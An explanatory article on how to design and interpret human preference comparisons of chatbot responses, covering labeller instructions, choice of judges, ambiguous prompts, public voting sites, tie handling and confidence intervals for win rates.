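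Hardly anyone wants invented details in a summary, so the user's wishes and the truthfulness rule usually favour the same output. The win rate might well have been similar if labellers had judged intent alone. The votes can't confirm this because they don't record which rule decided each comparison. A developer can avoid this problem by asking labellers which response in each pair the user would have wanted and, separately, which is more accurate. It can then report both results and how often they conflict. The second question takes labellers longer, especially if they have to look things up.

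### Other ways to put the question

The one sentence that OpenAI published about its GPT-4 instructions doesn't rank truthfulness against helpfulness. Labellers given only that sentence would have to decide for themselves how much to penalize an email for a false legal claim.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a variety of opinions would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They paid the workers to chat with a model about any task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and continued the conversation with the "more helpful and honest" one.

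Anthropic also collected votes on helpfulness and harm separately. In a second set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. Workers never had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single vote, so the votes in both sets are easier to interpret than InstructGPT's, but they don't show how people would make that trade-off.

These workers judged responses to their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess a stranger's intent. But they wrote the prompts because it was their job, so a worker could ask for a letter to a landlord without having a boiler that needed fixing.

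*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to real needs by having people compare responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One response used personal details the participant had supplied, and the other didn't. Participants were instructed to decide "which response you would prefer to receive as a user". After filtering, 87 participants and 821 judgements remained.

That question is nearly the same as InstructGPT's closing test, but here the user who wrote the prompt is the judge, so the answer is direct evidence of what the user prefers. When a labeller answers it about someone else's prompt, the answer is evidence of the labeller's taste. A developer therefore shouldn't copy wording from a study of prompt authors into the instructions for paid labellers.

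The participants also read that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have made them look for personal details they would otherwise have passed over. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the response with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. Either figure could have been different if participants hadn't been told about the difference in memory use.

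*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) went to the other extreme and gave workers someone else's preferences as numbers. In the published example, helpfulness and verbosity each had a weight of 0.7071, so they counted equally. Workers chose the answer that better matched the weights and earned one cent per comparison. People probably can't judge answers to four decimal places, and workers paid one cent probably wouldn't try.

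*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, has a more practical set of detailed rules. Its labellers could use a search engine to check facts. They rated each response on several scales, gave reasons in writing and then chose between the two. The top helpfulness rating goes to a response that matches the "spirit" of the prompt, which is close to the intent reading. The instructions rank overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity. But the overall score already takes the other four into account, so the order matters less than it seems.

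The guidelines are better on specific cases. For example, under them, labellers should weigh the effect of mistakes instead of counting them. If someone asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that wrongly names England but gets both right.

They also skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Ouyang and colleagues kept such prompts and applied a stricter rule to them. Skipping is safer if the labellers aren't experts, but the win rate then doesn't measure how well a model handles some of the most consequential questions people ask.

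Labellers who think two responses are tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. If 20% of pairs are really ties and the new model's response is shorter in 80% of them, the model gets 16 percentage points of its win rate from ties, instead of the 10 it would get from an even split. That six-point gain is large, and a reader who doesn't know the rule would attribute it to quality.

Here is how the different designs would probably treat the tenant's two emails:

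| Design | Judge | Main question | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, evaluation | Paid labeller | Is it truthful and harmless, then helpful? | Measured |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training data | Paid labeller | Is it helpful to the user? | Either |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Paid labeller | Would the user have wanted it? | Depends on the reading |
| Bai and colleagues | Worker who wrote the prompt | Which is more helpful and honest? | Forceful, unless the worker spots the false claim |
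| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Prompt author | Which would you prefer to receive? | Forceful, unless she knows the law |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Paid labeller with a search engine | Which is better overall? | Measured, if the labeller checks the claim |

### Evidence that wording changes verdicts

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when it should have given a plain answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the ball, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labellers may then have preferred hedged answers even to easy questions, and the reward model would have learned the same preference.

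The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by removing the instruction and training again. If they were right, labellers given the same instruction for evaluation will also reward the hedging, and a fault that the instruction caused will raise the win rate.

Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and they think this is probably why their models became somewhat more honest. Even so, workers still often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked them with one click.

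Instructions can also direct labellers' attention. Wang and colleagues told theirs to focus on substance. When a language model later sorted the labellers' written reasons, only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance worked, but labellers who have just read that substance matters may choose the nicer-looking response and then cite substance as the reason. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studied how features such as length and jargon affect judgements, told participants to pay close attention to "content and formatting". Its participants could reasonably have given formatting more weight than Wang's labellers did, so the two studies may disagree about style partly because their instructions differed.

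The reasons labellers gave in *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggest that they don't always follow such guidance. The guidelines say that length should usually have no direct effect on the choice, yet about one in three reasons mentioned it. Some of these mentions were probably legitimate, since labellers could use length to break ties and could penalise irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity. The count came from a search for common keywords, so it will have missed some mentions.

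*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* directly compares two wordings, but with a language model as the judge. GPT-5.2 tried to predict the participants' choices on 291 pairs where they had a strong preference. One instruction asked only which response the user would prefer. The other added criteria, such as using memories only where they suited the task, and a warning against favouring a response just for being longer or more personal. Accuracy was 58.1% with the first instruction and 59.6% with the second, a difference of about four pairs.

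That small change is the net result of larger ones. With the longer instruction, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 68.8% on responses written by Gemini, but fell from 66.7% to 50.0% on those written by Claude and fell slightly on those written by GPT-5.2. At least 22 or so verdicts must have changed, mostly cancelling each other out. There were only 45 Claude pairs, so the fall on those may be partly chance. People may also respond to instructions differently from a model, and Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect labellers' data.

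### Testing two wordings before the main comparison

A developer can test its own wording on its own prompts without waiting for that research. Suppose it is choosing between "Which response would you rather receive?" and "Which response would the person who wrote this prompt choose after checking both?" It randomly samples 200 pairs of responses from models A and B and has labellers judge every pair under both wordings, with no ties allowed.

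| | A wins under the second wording | B wins under the second wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins under the first wording | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| B wins under the first wording | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

Model A's win rate falls from 60% to 52% because 30 of the 200 verdicts moved from A to B and 14 moved from B to A, a net shift of 16.

Some verdicts would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time, so 44 changed verdicts out of 200 is not unusual. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the wording made no difference, about 22 verdicts should have changed in favour of each model.

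McNemar's test measures how surprising the imbalance is. It ignores the 156 verdicts that stayed the same, squares the difference between the two groups that moved, and divides by their sum:

(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 = 5.8

If the wording had no effect, a value this large would turn up only about 2% of the time. The developer can be fairly confident that the wording affects the win rate, but not about the size of the effect, because a 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points.

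Detecting smaller effects takes many more pairs. If the split had been 26 to 18, the shift would have been four points and the test statistic would have been 1.5, which could easily occur by chance. To detect a four-point shift as clearly as the eight-point one, the developer would need about 800 pairs.

The order of the wordings matters too. If everyone used the first wording on Monday and the second on Thursday, practice or boredom could cause the shift. The developer should therefore choose at random which wording comes first for each pair. If different labellers judge a pair under each wording, memory of an earlier choice can't affect the second judgement, but disagreements between labellers add noise. In that case, the developer should assign labellers to wordings at random, so that the stricter labellers don't all get the same wording. The calculation also treats the 200 pairs as independent,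 which understates the uncertainty if a handful of labellers judged them all.

Someone should also read the 44 pairs where the preference changed. If most of the 30 contain a factual error in A's response, the second wording is making labellers check facts, as intended. If labellers misread "after checking both" as a request to pick the more cautious response, the developer should rewrite the instruction and run the test again. The pairs are worth reading even if the changes split evenly, because the wording may help A on one type of task and B on another.

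The right wording depends on what the developer wants to measure, so the pilot can't determine it. The developer should choose the wording before it sees which one favours its new model. It should also publish how much the win rate changed between wordings, because a reader who knows that a reasonable change of wording moves the win rate by eight points will give little weight to a 54% result.

### A model instruction

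The instruction below uses the informed-choice reading, because a false claim that pleases the user shouldn't win. It is meant to change only what the user knows about the responses, not their aims or taste. Labellers can mark the user's intent as unclear but still have to vote, so the developer can calculate the win rate with and without those prompts. If the new model wins 60% of 850 clear prompts and 48% of 150 unclear ones, its overall win rate is 58.2%, and its whole lead comes from the clear prompts.

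It isn't suitable for judging responses to dangerous requests, since a well-informed user may still want a dangerous answer. The developer should test responses to these requests separately, as Bai and colleagues did.

> You will see a prompt that a real person sent to a chatbot, including any earlier messages, and two responses. Decide which response that person would choose if they had checked both for mistakes. Assume they have the aims and taste the prompt suggests. Do not choose the response you would want for yourself, or the one you think would be good for them. You may search the web to check facts. Give a mistake as much weight as the person would if they knew about it. Consider length and formatting only if they affect how well the response suits this person's task. Choose "much better" or "slightly better" for A or B, or "about the same". If neither response is usable, choose "both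 fail". If the prompt could mean different things and your choice depends on the meaning, tick "intent unclear", note the meanings, and answer for the one you think most likely. Skip the prompt if you don't know the language well, if you can't judge the subject even after a search, or if you see details that could identify a private person. Tell us which reason applies.

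## Choosing who judges

A developer could ask a labeller, a housing lawyer or the tenant herself to compare the tenant's two emails, using the same instructions. The lawyer knows that the claim about withholding rent is false, and the tenant knows whether she wants to sound furious. The labeller may know neither, but can judge dozens of other pairs the same day.

| Judge | Knows best | Cost | Likely mistakes |
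|---|---|---|---|
| Hired labeller | The instructions, and how responses usually go wrong | Minutes per short comparison, and easy to hire | Guesses the wrong intent, misses specialist errors |
| Subject expert | Whether the response is correct | Higher pay, and over an hour on long tasks | Applies professional standards the user doesn't share |
| Prompt author | What she meant and what she will do with the response | Little or no pay, but hard to reach | Misses errors she can't recognise, may prefer flattery |

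### How OpenAI screened its labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Customers' prompts could be upsetting or controversial, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful responses and understand how different groups might react to them. They assessed candidates in four ways:

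- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed tact, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
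- Candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. (For legal reasons, the researchers couldn't hire by demographic group.)

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the writing. They were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

Measuring agreement with the researchers is a reasonable way to find careful people, but it also favours people who share the researchers' taste. A candidate who understood customers better than the researchers did could have lost marks for it. None of the tests compared a candidate's guess about what a customer meant with the customer's own account.

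Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35 and none were over 64. Nine in ten had a degree, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). A labeller who has never rented a home in the user's country may not know how blunt a tenant's letter to a landlord can be there. Some labellers used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

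Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of labellers small because that made it easier to stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time. To save money, they collected only one label for most comparisons. They acknowledge that the team did not represent everyone who would use the models. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the votes of labellers from that group should perhaps count for more.

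InstructGPT was trained on these labellers' preferences, so a high win rate among them might only have shown that it had learned their taste. To check, the researchers hired a second set of labellers from the same two suppliers without screening them, and used none of their work for training. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labellers did (77.3% against 72.6%). Screening therefore seems to have made little difference to the win rate, though it may have helped with the rare harmful responses.

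The researchers ran a similar check on their reward models. They split the labellers into five groups, trained the models on the choices of four groups and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were 69.6% accurate, only about three percentage points lower than for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the labellers as a whole.

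Both checks compare labellers with other labellers. If everyone on both teams took "make this stronger" as a request for firmness, but the customer wanted anger, the teams would agree and both be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues admit that a user's real intention could differ from what a labeller inferred "from only reading the prompt", but they did not measure how often this happened.

### What experts add

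Most research on who should judge comes from web search, where companies have long paid people to rate results. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) describes an earlier comparison of experts and general assessors on programming and biomedical searches. The experts gave better judgements, while the general assessors seemed to give too much weight to whether words from the query stood out in the results. A labeller who doesn't know a subject could make the same mistake when comparing chatbot responses, by preferring the one that repeats the prompt's technical terms.

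Another study they review used three groups: people who had written the search topics, experts who hadn't, and non-experts who hadn't either. The experts agreed with the writers more than the non-experts did. Perhaps a specialist can often tell what someone asking a question needs. For example, a housing lawyer who has met many tenants with broken boilers usually has a fair idea of what the next one wants.

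She may also judge the emails as a lawyer would. An email that cites the relevant statute and reads like a solicitor's letter might impress her, but the tenant would feel silly sending it. A developer that uses experts should therefore tell them, as it tells its other judges, to judge on the user's behalf.

Cost is the main obstacle to using experts. Suppose 150 of 1,000 prompts need specialist knowledge. Labellers would need 85 hours to spend six minutes on each of the other 850, and experts would need another 75 hours, at a much higher rate, to spend half an hour on each of the 150. Fifteen percent of the prompts would take nearly half the time and probably most of the money. The usual alternative is to skip these prompts, as InstructGPT's labellers generally did.

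A cheaper option is to let labellers choose what they judge. In one search study that Chouldechova and Mease describe, assessors who picked queries from a list reported knowing more about them than assessors who were randomly assigned the same queries. The assessors who picked were also less likely to change their minds about a query's meaning after judging the results. The developer would still have to assign the prompts that nobody picks, which may well be the confusing ones.

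### Searchers judging their own queries

Chouldechova and Mease also ran experiments to test whether people judge better when the query is their own. Over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their Google history and submit searches they had made for personal reasons. They collected 23,530 queries and called the person who submitted each one its owner.

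In each of six experiments, the owner of a query and five other assessors chosen at random from the pool saw two sets of ten search results side by side. They were told to pick the side they would prefer if they had issued the query. Nothing on the screen showed whose query it was, so owners could recognise their own only from memory.

Five of the experiments had a right answer, because the researchers deliberately made one set of results worse, for example by moving lower-ranked ones towards the top. They assumed that Google's order is better on average than any rearrangement of it. An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse set.

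Owners had the higher average score in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049. If "no preference" counts as half a win, that is a difference of 0.15 to 2.5 percentage points in the win rate. The difference was statistically significant in three of the experiments.

Even a small difference can save a lot of work, because the number of judgements needed to detect an improvement falls with the square of the average score. If the average rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and the spread of scores stays the same, the developer needs only about half as many judgements. Chouldechova and Mease calculated the smallest number of assessors that would have shown each better set to be better:

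| How the researchers made one set worse | Owners needed | Other assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Used results 42–50 instead of 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Swapped two results near the top with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Inserted results 11 and 12 near the top | 60 | 60 |
| Inserted result 21 in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Searched without the query's third word | 24 | 43 |

Query owners helped most in the last experiment, which used only queries of at least five words, presumably because they knew why they had included each word.

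Owners had already run these searches, so part of their advantage may come from recognising Google's original results. The first experiment in the table largely avoids this problem because, apart from the top result, neither set came from Google's first page. Owners still did better in that experiment, by about 0.04.

In all five experiments, the other assessors also preferred the better set on average, but less clearly than the owners did. The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew the right answer in advance. The other assessors were fairly negative about the change, while the owners were roughly neutral and Google's measurements from live traffic were too. Asking only the other assessors might therefore have led Google to reject a harmless change. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was, so outside researchers can't check this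 interpretation.

The evidence from search is mixed. Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier analysis of TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search systems. It found no substantial difference in how the systems compared when someone other than the topic's author judged the results.

The gap may or may not be larger for chatbots. A prompt is often longer than a search query and tells the judge more about what the user wants. But a chatbot's response has a tone, length and level of detail that can suit one user and annoy another, whereas a list of links mostly has to contain the right page.

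### When outsiders share a mistake

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, compared labels from people and language models with careful feedback from real searchers. Crowd workers with little training matched the searchers least closely, trained and closely monitored raters matched them more closely, and language models matched them most closely.

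They warn that collecting more labels can't correct a misunderstanding that the labellers share. For example, some people type a website's name into a search engine because they want to go to that site. Labellers who don't realise this won't reward the engine for putting the site first.

Thomas and colleagues still needed the searchers' feedback to choose a language model and the wording of its instructions, because small changes to the wording changed the models' accuracy unpredictably. A chatbot developer could similarly collect a few hundred judgements from the people who wrote the prompts and use them to decide which labellers, instructions or model judges to trust with the rest.

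Outsiders also find it difficult to read people's feelings. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users in the United States label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, using a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outsiders labelled each post. Three shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

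| Judge | Share of the author's labels found | Share of the judge's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
| People different from the author | 24% | 36% |
| Language models | 50% | 38% |

These figures are averages across the emotions. The models scored best overall because they found more of the authors' labels, but the labels they gave were no more accurate than those from similar people. Sharing a background with the author helped people a little.

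Choosing from 28 labels is much harder than choosing between two responses, so these low scores don't mean labellers misjudge most prompts. The study is relevant because labellers also have to guess how someone feels from a short text. For example, whether the tenant wants the forceful email depends largely on how angry she is.

### Guessing for chatbot users

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the task because people judged chatbot responses on behalf of a user, but in both studies the user was invented.

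Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try out models informally on their own tasks. They wrote descriptions of four programmers and had language models judge answers to the same coding prompts from each programmer's point of view. The judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of prompts when judging for a beginner and on 91% when judging for an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 often gave short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, like a tutor.

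A labeller who sees only the prompt often can't tell which kind of user sent it. But the profiles of invented programmers probably make this problem look larger than it is. When the researchers based a profile on a real YouTube channel about advanced coding, GPT-5.1 won only 28% of 25 comparisons, probably because the channel also favours simple explanations.

Itzhak and colleagues checked the model judges by asking six graduate students to judge some of the same comparisons for the beginner and the advanced developer. Pairs of students chose the same winner 94% of the time on the original prompts, but 40% of the time on prompts the researchers had rewritten to include the user's background and wishes.

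This is surprising, since a prompt that describes the user should make the choice easier. But the rewritten prompts were longer and produced longer answers. The students found the work exhausting, sometimes skimmed, and struggled to tell whether an answer met technical requests they didn't share or fully understand. Only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the result noisy and inconclusive. The 94% is probably inflated, because they left out comparisons on which the model judges didn't agree enough.

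Even so, the students' difficulties suggest that more information about the user won't help labellers much if they lack the time or knowledge to use it. Malaviya and colleagues' human judges likewise barely changed their verdict on Gemini and GPT-4o when the judges, but not the models, could see the extra context.

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had chatbots book hotels and restaurants for simulated users, each with an assigned personality trait such as openness. Two paid annotators read 175 pairs of conversations and guessed which system in each pair the user would find more satisfying. They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. When neither called a tie, they agreed 65.1% of the time.

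When two annotators choose opposite systems, one of them must be wrong about what the user prefers, if the user has a preference. The annotators disagreed 34.9% of the time, so at least 17% of their guesses would have been wrong, one for each disagreement. The true figure could be much higher, because two annotators can agree and both be wrong. It can't be measured here, because a language model played the users and there were no real preferences to check against.

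*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had real users make the choices, and GPT-5.2 correctly predicted those choices less than 60% of the time. Other people might predict them better or worse than a model does.

None of these studies had paid labellers and prompt authors judge the same pairs of chatbot responses. That comparison would help most in interpreting a result like GPT-4's 70.2%, and a developer with millions of users is in the best position to make it.

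### When ambiguity changes the winner

Suppose labellers and prompt authors both prefer model A to model B on 60% of clear prompts. On ambiguous prompts, labellers have to guess what the author meant, and they still prefer A's confident answers 60% of the time. The authors know what they meant and prefer A on only 30% of these prompts, because B more often allows for their meaning or asks about it.

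| Ambiguous share of prompts | A's win rate with labellers | A's win rate with authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 54% |
| One third | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 48% |

At 20%, A's win rate among the authors is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, so A still wins, but by less than in the labellers' votes. At 40%, it is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%, and B wins.

The labellers' result is 60% in every row, so the developer can't tell from the total that anything is wrong. Collecting ten times as many votes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Reporting the win rate by task wouldn't help either, because the labellers' preference is the same on both kinds of prompt.

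The share of ambiguous prompts in real traffic could be high enough to matter. Malaviya and colleagues' classifier labelled 18% of the queries they studied as lacking information essential to answering, and at that share the win rate among prompt authors would be 54.6%. But the 30-point gap between labellers and prompt authors is invented and may be far too large. In the search experiments with a known answer, the owners' advantage never exceeded about 2.5 points overall. A gap of that size would change the winner only in a close contest.

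The direction of the mistakes matters as much as their number. If labellers' mistakes favour each model about equally often, the votes move towards an even split, but the better model usually still wins, as in those search experiments. In the example here, nearly all the extra mistakes favour A.

A developer can look for ambiguous prompts before anyone votes. Two labellers read each prompt without seeing the responses and write down what they think the user wants. If one writes "sound angrier" and the other writes "make the case more convincing", the prompt is ambiguous. This method catches more ambiguous prompts than a box marked "intent unclear", because a labeller who is sure of the wrong meaning has no reason to tick the box. It will still miss prompts that both labellers misread in the same way.

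### Asking the authors

Chouldechova and Mease thought it impossible to trace the people behind logged searches and ask them to judge results, so they started with assessors and collected queries from them. A chatbot developer can ask users more easily, by showing them two responses during the conversation and asking which is better, while they still have the problem and remember what they meant.

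The people who answer won't be typical of all users, so the developer should record how many people it asked and how many answered, and compare the voters' tasks with everyone else's.

Recruiting people to submit their old prompts gives the developer more control, but it affects which prompts are collected. The queries that Chouldechova and Mease collected had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google searches. People often correct a misspelled search immediately, and the volunteers may have picked the corrected version. The instructions also discouraged them from including anything highly personal. People choosing prompts from their ChatGPT history would probably also leave out the messy and embarrassing ones.

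Authors are also hard to keep as judges. Some of the search assessors would inevitably drop out of any long study, leaving nobody to judge the queries they wrote. A chatbot developer needs new judgements each time it trains a new model, but the tenant won't want to compare emails about a boiler that her landlord fixed a year ago.

Chouldechova and Mease nevertheless expected search companies to rely more on owners as they personalised results. They thought outsiders' judgements might become "completely useless for many experiments". Chatbots that remember earlier conversations create the same problem for preference comparisons. If a response mentions that the landlord ignored a complaint in March, the tenant will see that this is relevant, but a labeller who hasn't seen the earlier conversation may think the model invented it.

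For most developers, the best use of preferences from the users who wrote the prompts is to check the labellers' choices. For example, 500 users could choose between two responses to their own prompts and agree to let labellers see the same pairs.

| | Author prefers A | Author prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller prefers A | 190 | 110 | 300 |
| Labeller prefers B | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 260 | 240 | 500 |

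The labellers prefer A on 60% of the pairs and the users who wrote the prompts prefer it on 52%, so the labellers overstate A's win rate by eight points. If labellers then prefer A on 61% of a larger sample of 5,000 prompts, the developer can subtract the eight points and estimate that the users who wrote those prompts would have preferred it on 53%. The correction is rough, since a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 13 points. It also assumes that the 500 users who voted are like the users who wrote the other prompts.

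The 180 disagreements are worth reading. If the author preferred a response with a false legal claim, the labeller may have been right to reject it, and in that case correcting towards the author's vote would make the test worse. If the labeller misread the request, the author's vote is better evidence. The developer should decide which meaning of "would have wanted" it is testing before using the authors' votes as the standard.

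### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena and similar sites have the people who write the prompts judge the responses. These visitors know what they meant, don't have to guess at someone else's circumstances, and can ask a follow-up question before voting. The sites also collect far more votes than most developers could afford to pay labellers for, because visitors vote for free.

In exchange, the site gives up control over who votes. Its voters are people who have heard of it and are willing to compare chatbots. Someone who uses ChatGPT twice a month to write to her landlord is unlikely to be one of them. The site can give less weight to some kinds of prompt, but it can't collect votes from people who never visit.

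Many of the prompts are also written to test the models. When a visitor writes a riddle, her vote is good evidence of which response she preferred, but she already knows the solution and doesn't need the response. A model that is good at riddles but mediocre at letters will do better on the site than in ordinary use. Copilot Arena reduces this problem by having programmers vote on suggestions for code they are writing, though they may vote in a hurry.

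Visitors also get no instructions to check facts or put truthfulness first. Their votes therefore fit the choice reading, and a response can win with a false claim that they don't recognise as false.

Public rankings also give developers a reason to aim for the ranking itself. They can train for the site, as Karpathy complained. They can also gain a few points without improving anything if the site lets them test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Suppose ten versions are all exactly as good as their rival, and each receives 1,000 votes. Chance will typically move each version's score about 1.6 points away from 50%. The highest of the ten will average about 52.4%, equivalent to a lead of about 17 Elo points. If the developer publishes only that score, readers will mistake chance for a modest improvement.

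Testing several versions is a sensible way to develop a model, and the versions may really differ. The site can allow this without misleading readers if it publishes the number of versions tested, discards the votes used to choose the winner, and collects new votes on the version that the public can use.

Organised voting is harder to prevent. If 2% of votes come from people who recognise a model's style and always choose it, a model that would otherwise win 50% of its comparisons will win 51%. This gain is small, but the gap between the top models on a ranking can be smaller. Paid labellers have less reason to vote this way, and a developer can check the work of any labeller it suspects.

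## Computing the win rate and its uncertainty

Calculating the win rate takes one division, but the developer first has to decide how to count ties. Suppose labellers compare two models on 100 prompts and record 45 wins for the new model, 25 losses and 30 ties.

| Rule | Calculation | New model's win rate | Baseline's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 45 / 70 | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (45 + 15) / 100 | 60% | 40% |
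| Count a tie as a non-win | 45 / 100 | 45% | 25% |

When ties count as non-wins, the two models' win rates no longer add up to 100%, so 50% no longer marks an even contest. At 45%, the new model seems to have lost, although it won almost twice as often as the baseline. In one part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's response with memory on 48.1% of pairs and its response without memory on 36.5%, and called the rest ties. The response with memory has a win rate of 56.9% if ties are left out and 55.8% if each counts as half a win, but a reader who saw only "48.1%" might conclude that memory made the responses worse.

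Dropping ties can make a trivial lead look large. A model with nine wins, one loss and 990 ties would have a 90% win rate, even though raters had no preference in 99% of comparisons.

Counting a tie as half a win is usually best. Every comparison stays in the total, and the win rate is about what a forced choice would give if labellers who saw no difference picked at random. Chatbot Arena does the equivalent by treating each win or loss as two matches with the same outcome, and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Whichever rule a developer prefers, it should publish its counts of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply another.

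OpenAI reports a 70.2% win rate for GPT-4 without saying how it counted ties. If labellers called a tie on 10% of the prompts, counting each tie as half a win would change the rate to 68.2% if OpenAI had dropped ties, or to 75.2% if it had counted them as non-wins.

### The interval around 70.2%

Another 5,214 prompts would have given a slightly different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, and uses standard formulas to estimate how far the sample's result is likely to be from the pool's. For a win rate w based on n independent verdicts, the standard error is:

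SE = √(w(1 − w) / n)

For GPT-4, the standard error is √(0.702 × 0.298 / 5,214), or 0.63 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the win rate ± 1.96 standard errors, or ± 1.2 points, so it runs from 69.0% to 71.4%. If OpenAI drew many new samples of the same size and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the win rate for the whole pool. That pool contains only prompts that would have passed OpenAI's filters, so the interval doesn't cover the prompts OpenAI removed.

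InstructGPT's wider intervals, of ± 3 and ± 4 points, are about what 500 independent comparisons would give.

The formula is for verdicts that are either a win or a loss. If ties count as half a win, the scores are less spread out and the interval is narrower. In the example with 30 ties, the 60% win rate has an interval of ± 8.0 points, while the win-or-loss formula would give ± 9.6. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models mistakenly used the same formula even for tests that award partial marks.

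Miller also separates the uncertainty due to the choice of test questions from the uncertainty due to randomness in a model's answers. Suppose a model's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. Collecting and judging a second pair of responses to every prompt then reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while judging the same number of additional pairs on new prompts reduces it by half. Even with unlimited responses to the same prompts, the variance would fall by only two-thirds.

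### Several verdicts from one user or labeller

The 5,214 verdicts are probably not independent. Someone who likes short answers and sends ten prompts may give the terser model ten similar advantages, so ten prompts from one user are less informative than one prompt from each of ten users. A common shortcut is to multiply the variance by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per user, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on two prompts from the same user, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The interval widens by the square root of 1.9, from ± 1.2 to ± 1.7 points, and the 5,214 verdicts give about the same precision as 2,740 independent ones. The number of prompts per user and the correlation are both guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published how many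 users the prompts came from.

A developer with the data can calculate the effect of grouping with Miller's formula. For each pair of scores from the same group, it multiplies their differences from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. When Miller tried it on a maths test that has the same 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large as the simple formula gave. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was about three times as large. If ten prompts from one user were as alike as ten translations of one question, GPT-4's interval would be ± 2.3 points.

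Labellers can have the same effect, because one may consistently favour a certain style. If 40 labellers judged about 130 prompts each, a correlation of only 0.02 between verdicts by the same labeller would widen the interval to about ± 2.4 points, since even a weak correlation adds up over 130 verdicts. A developer that wants its result to hold for other labellers therefore gains more from hiring extra people than from giving the same people more prompts.

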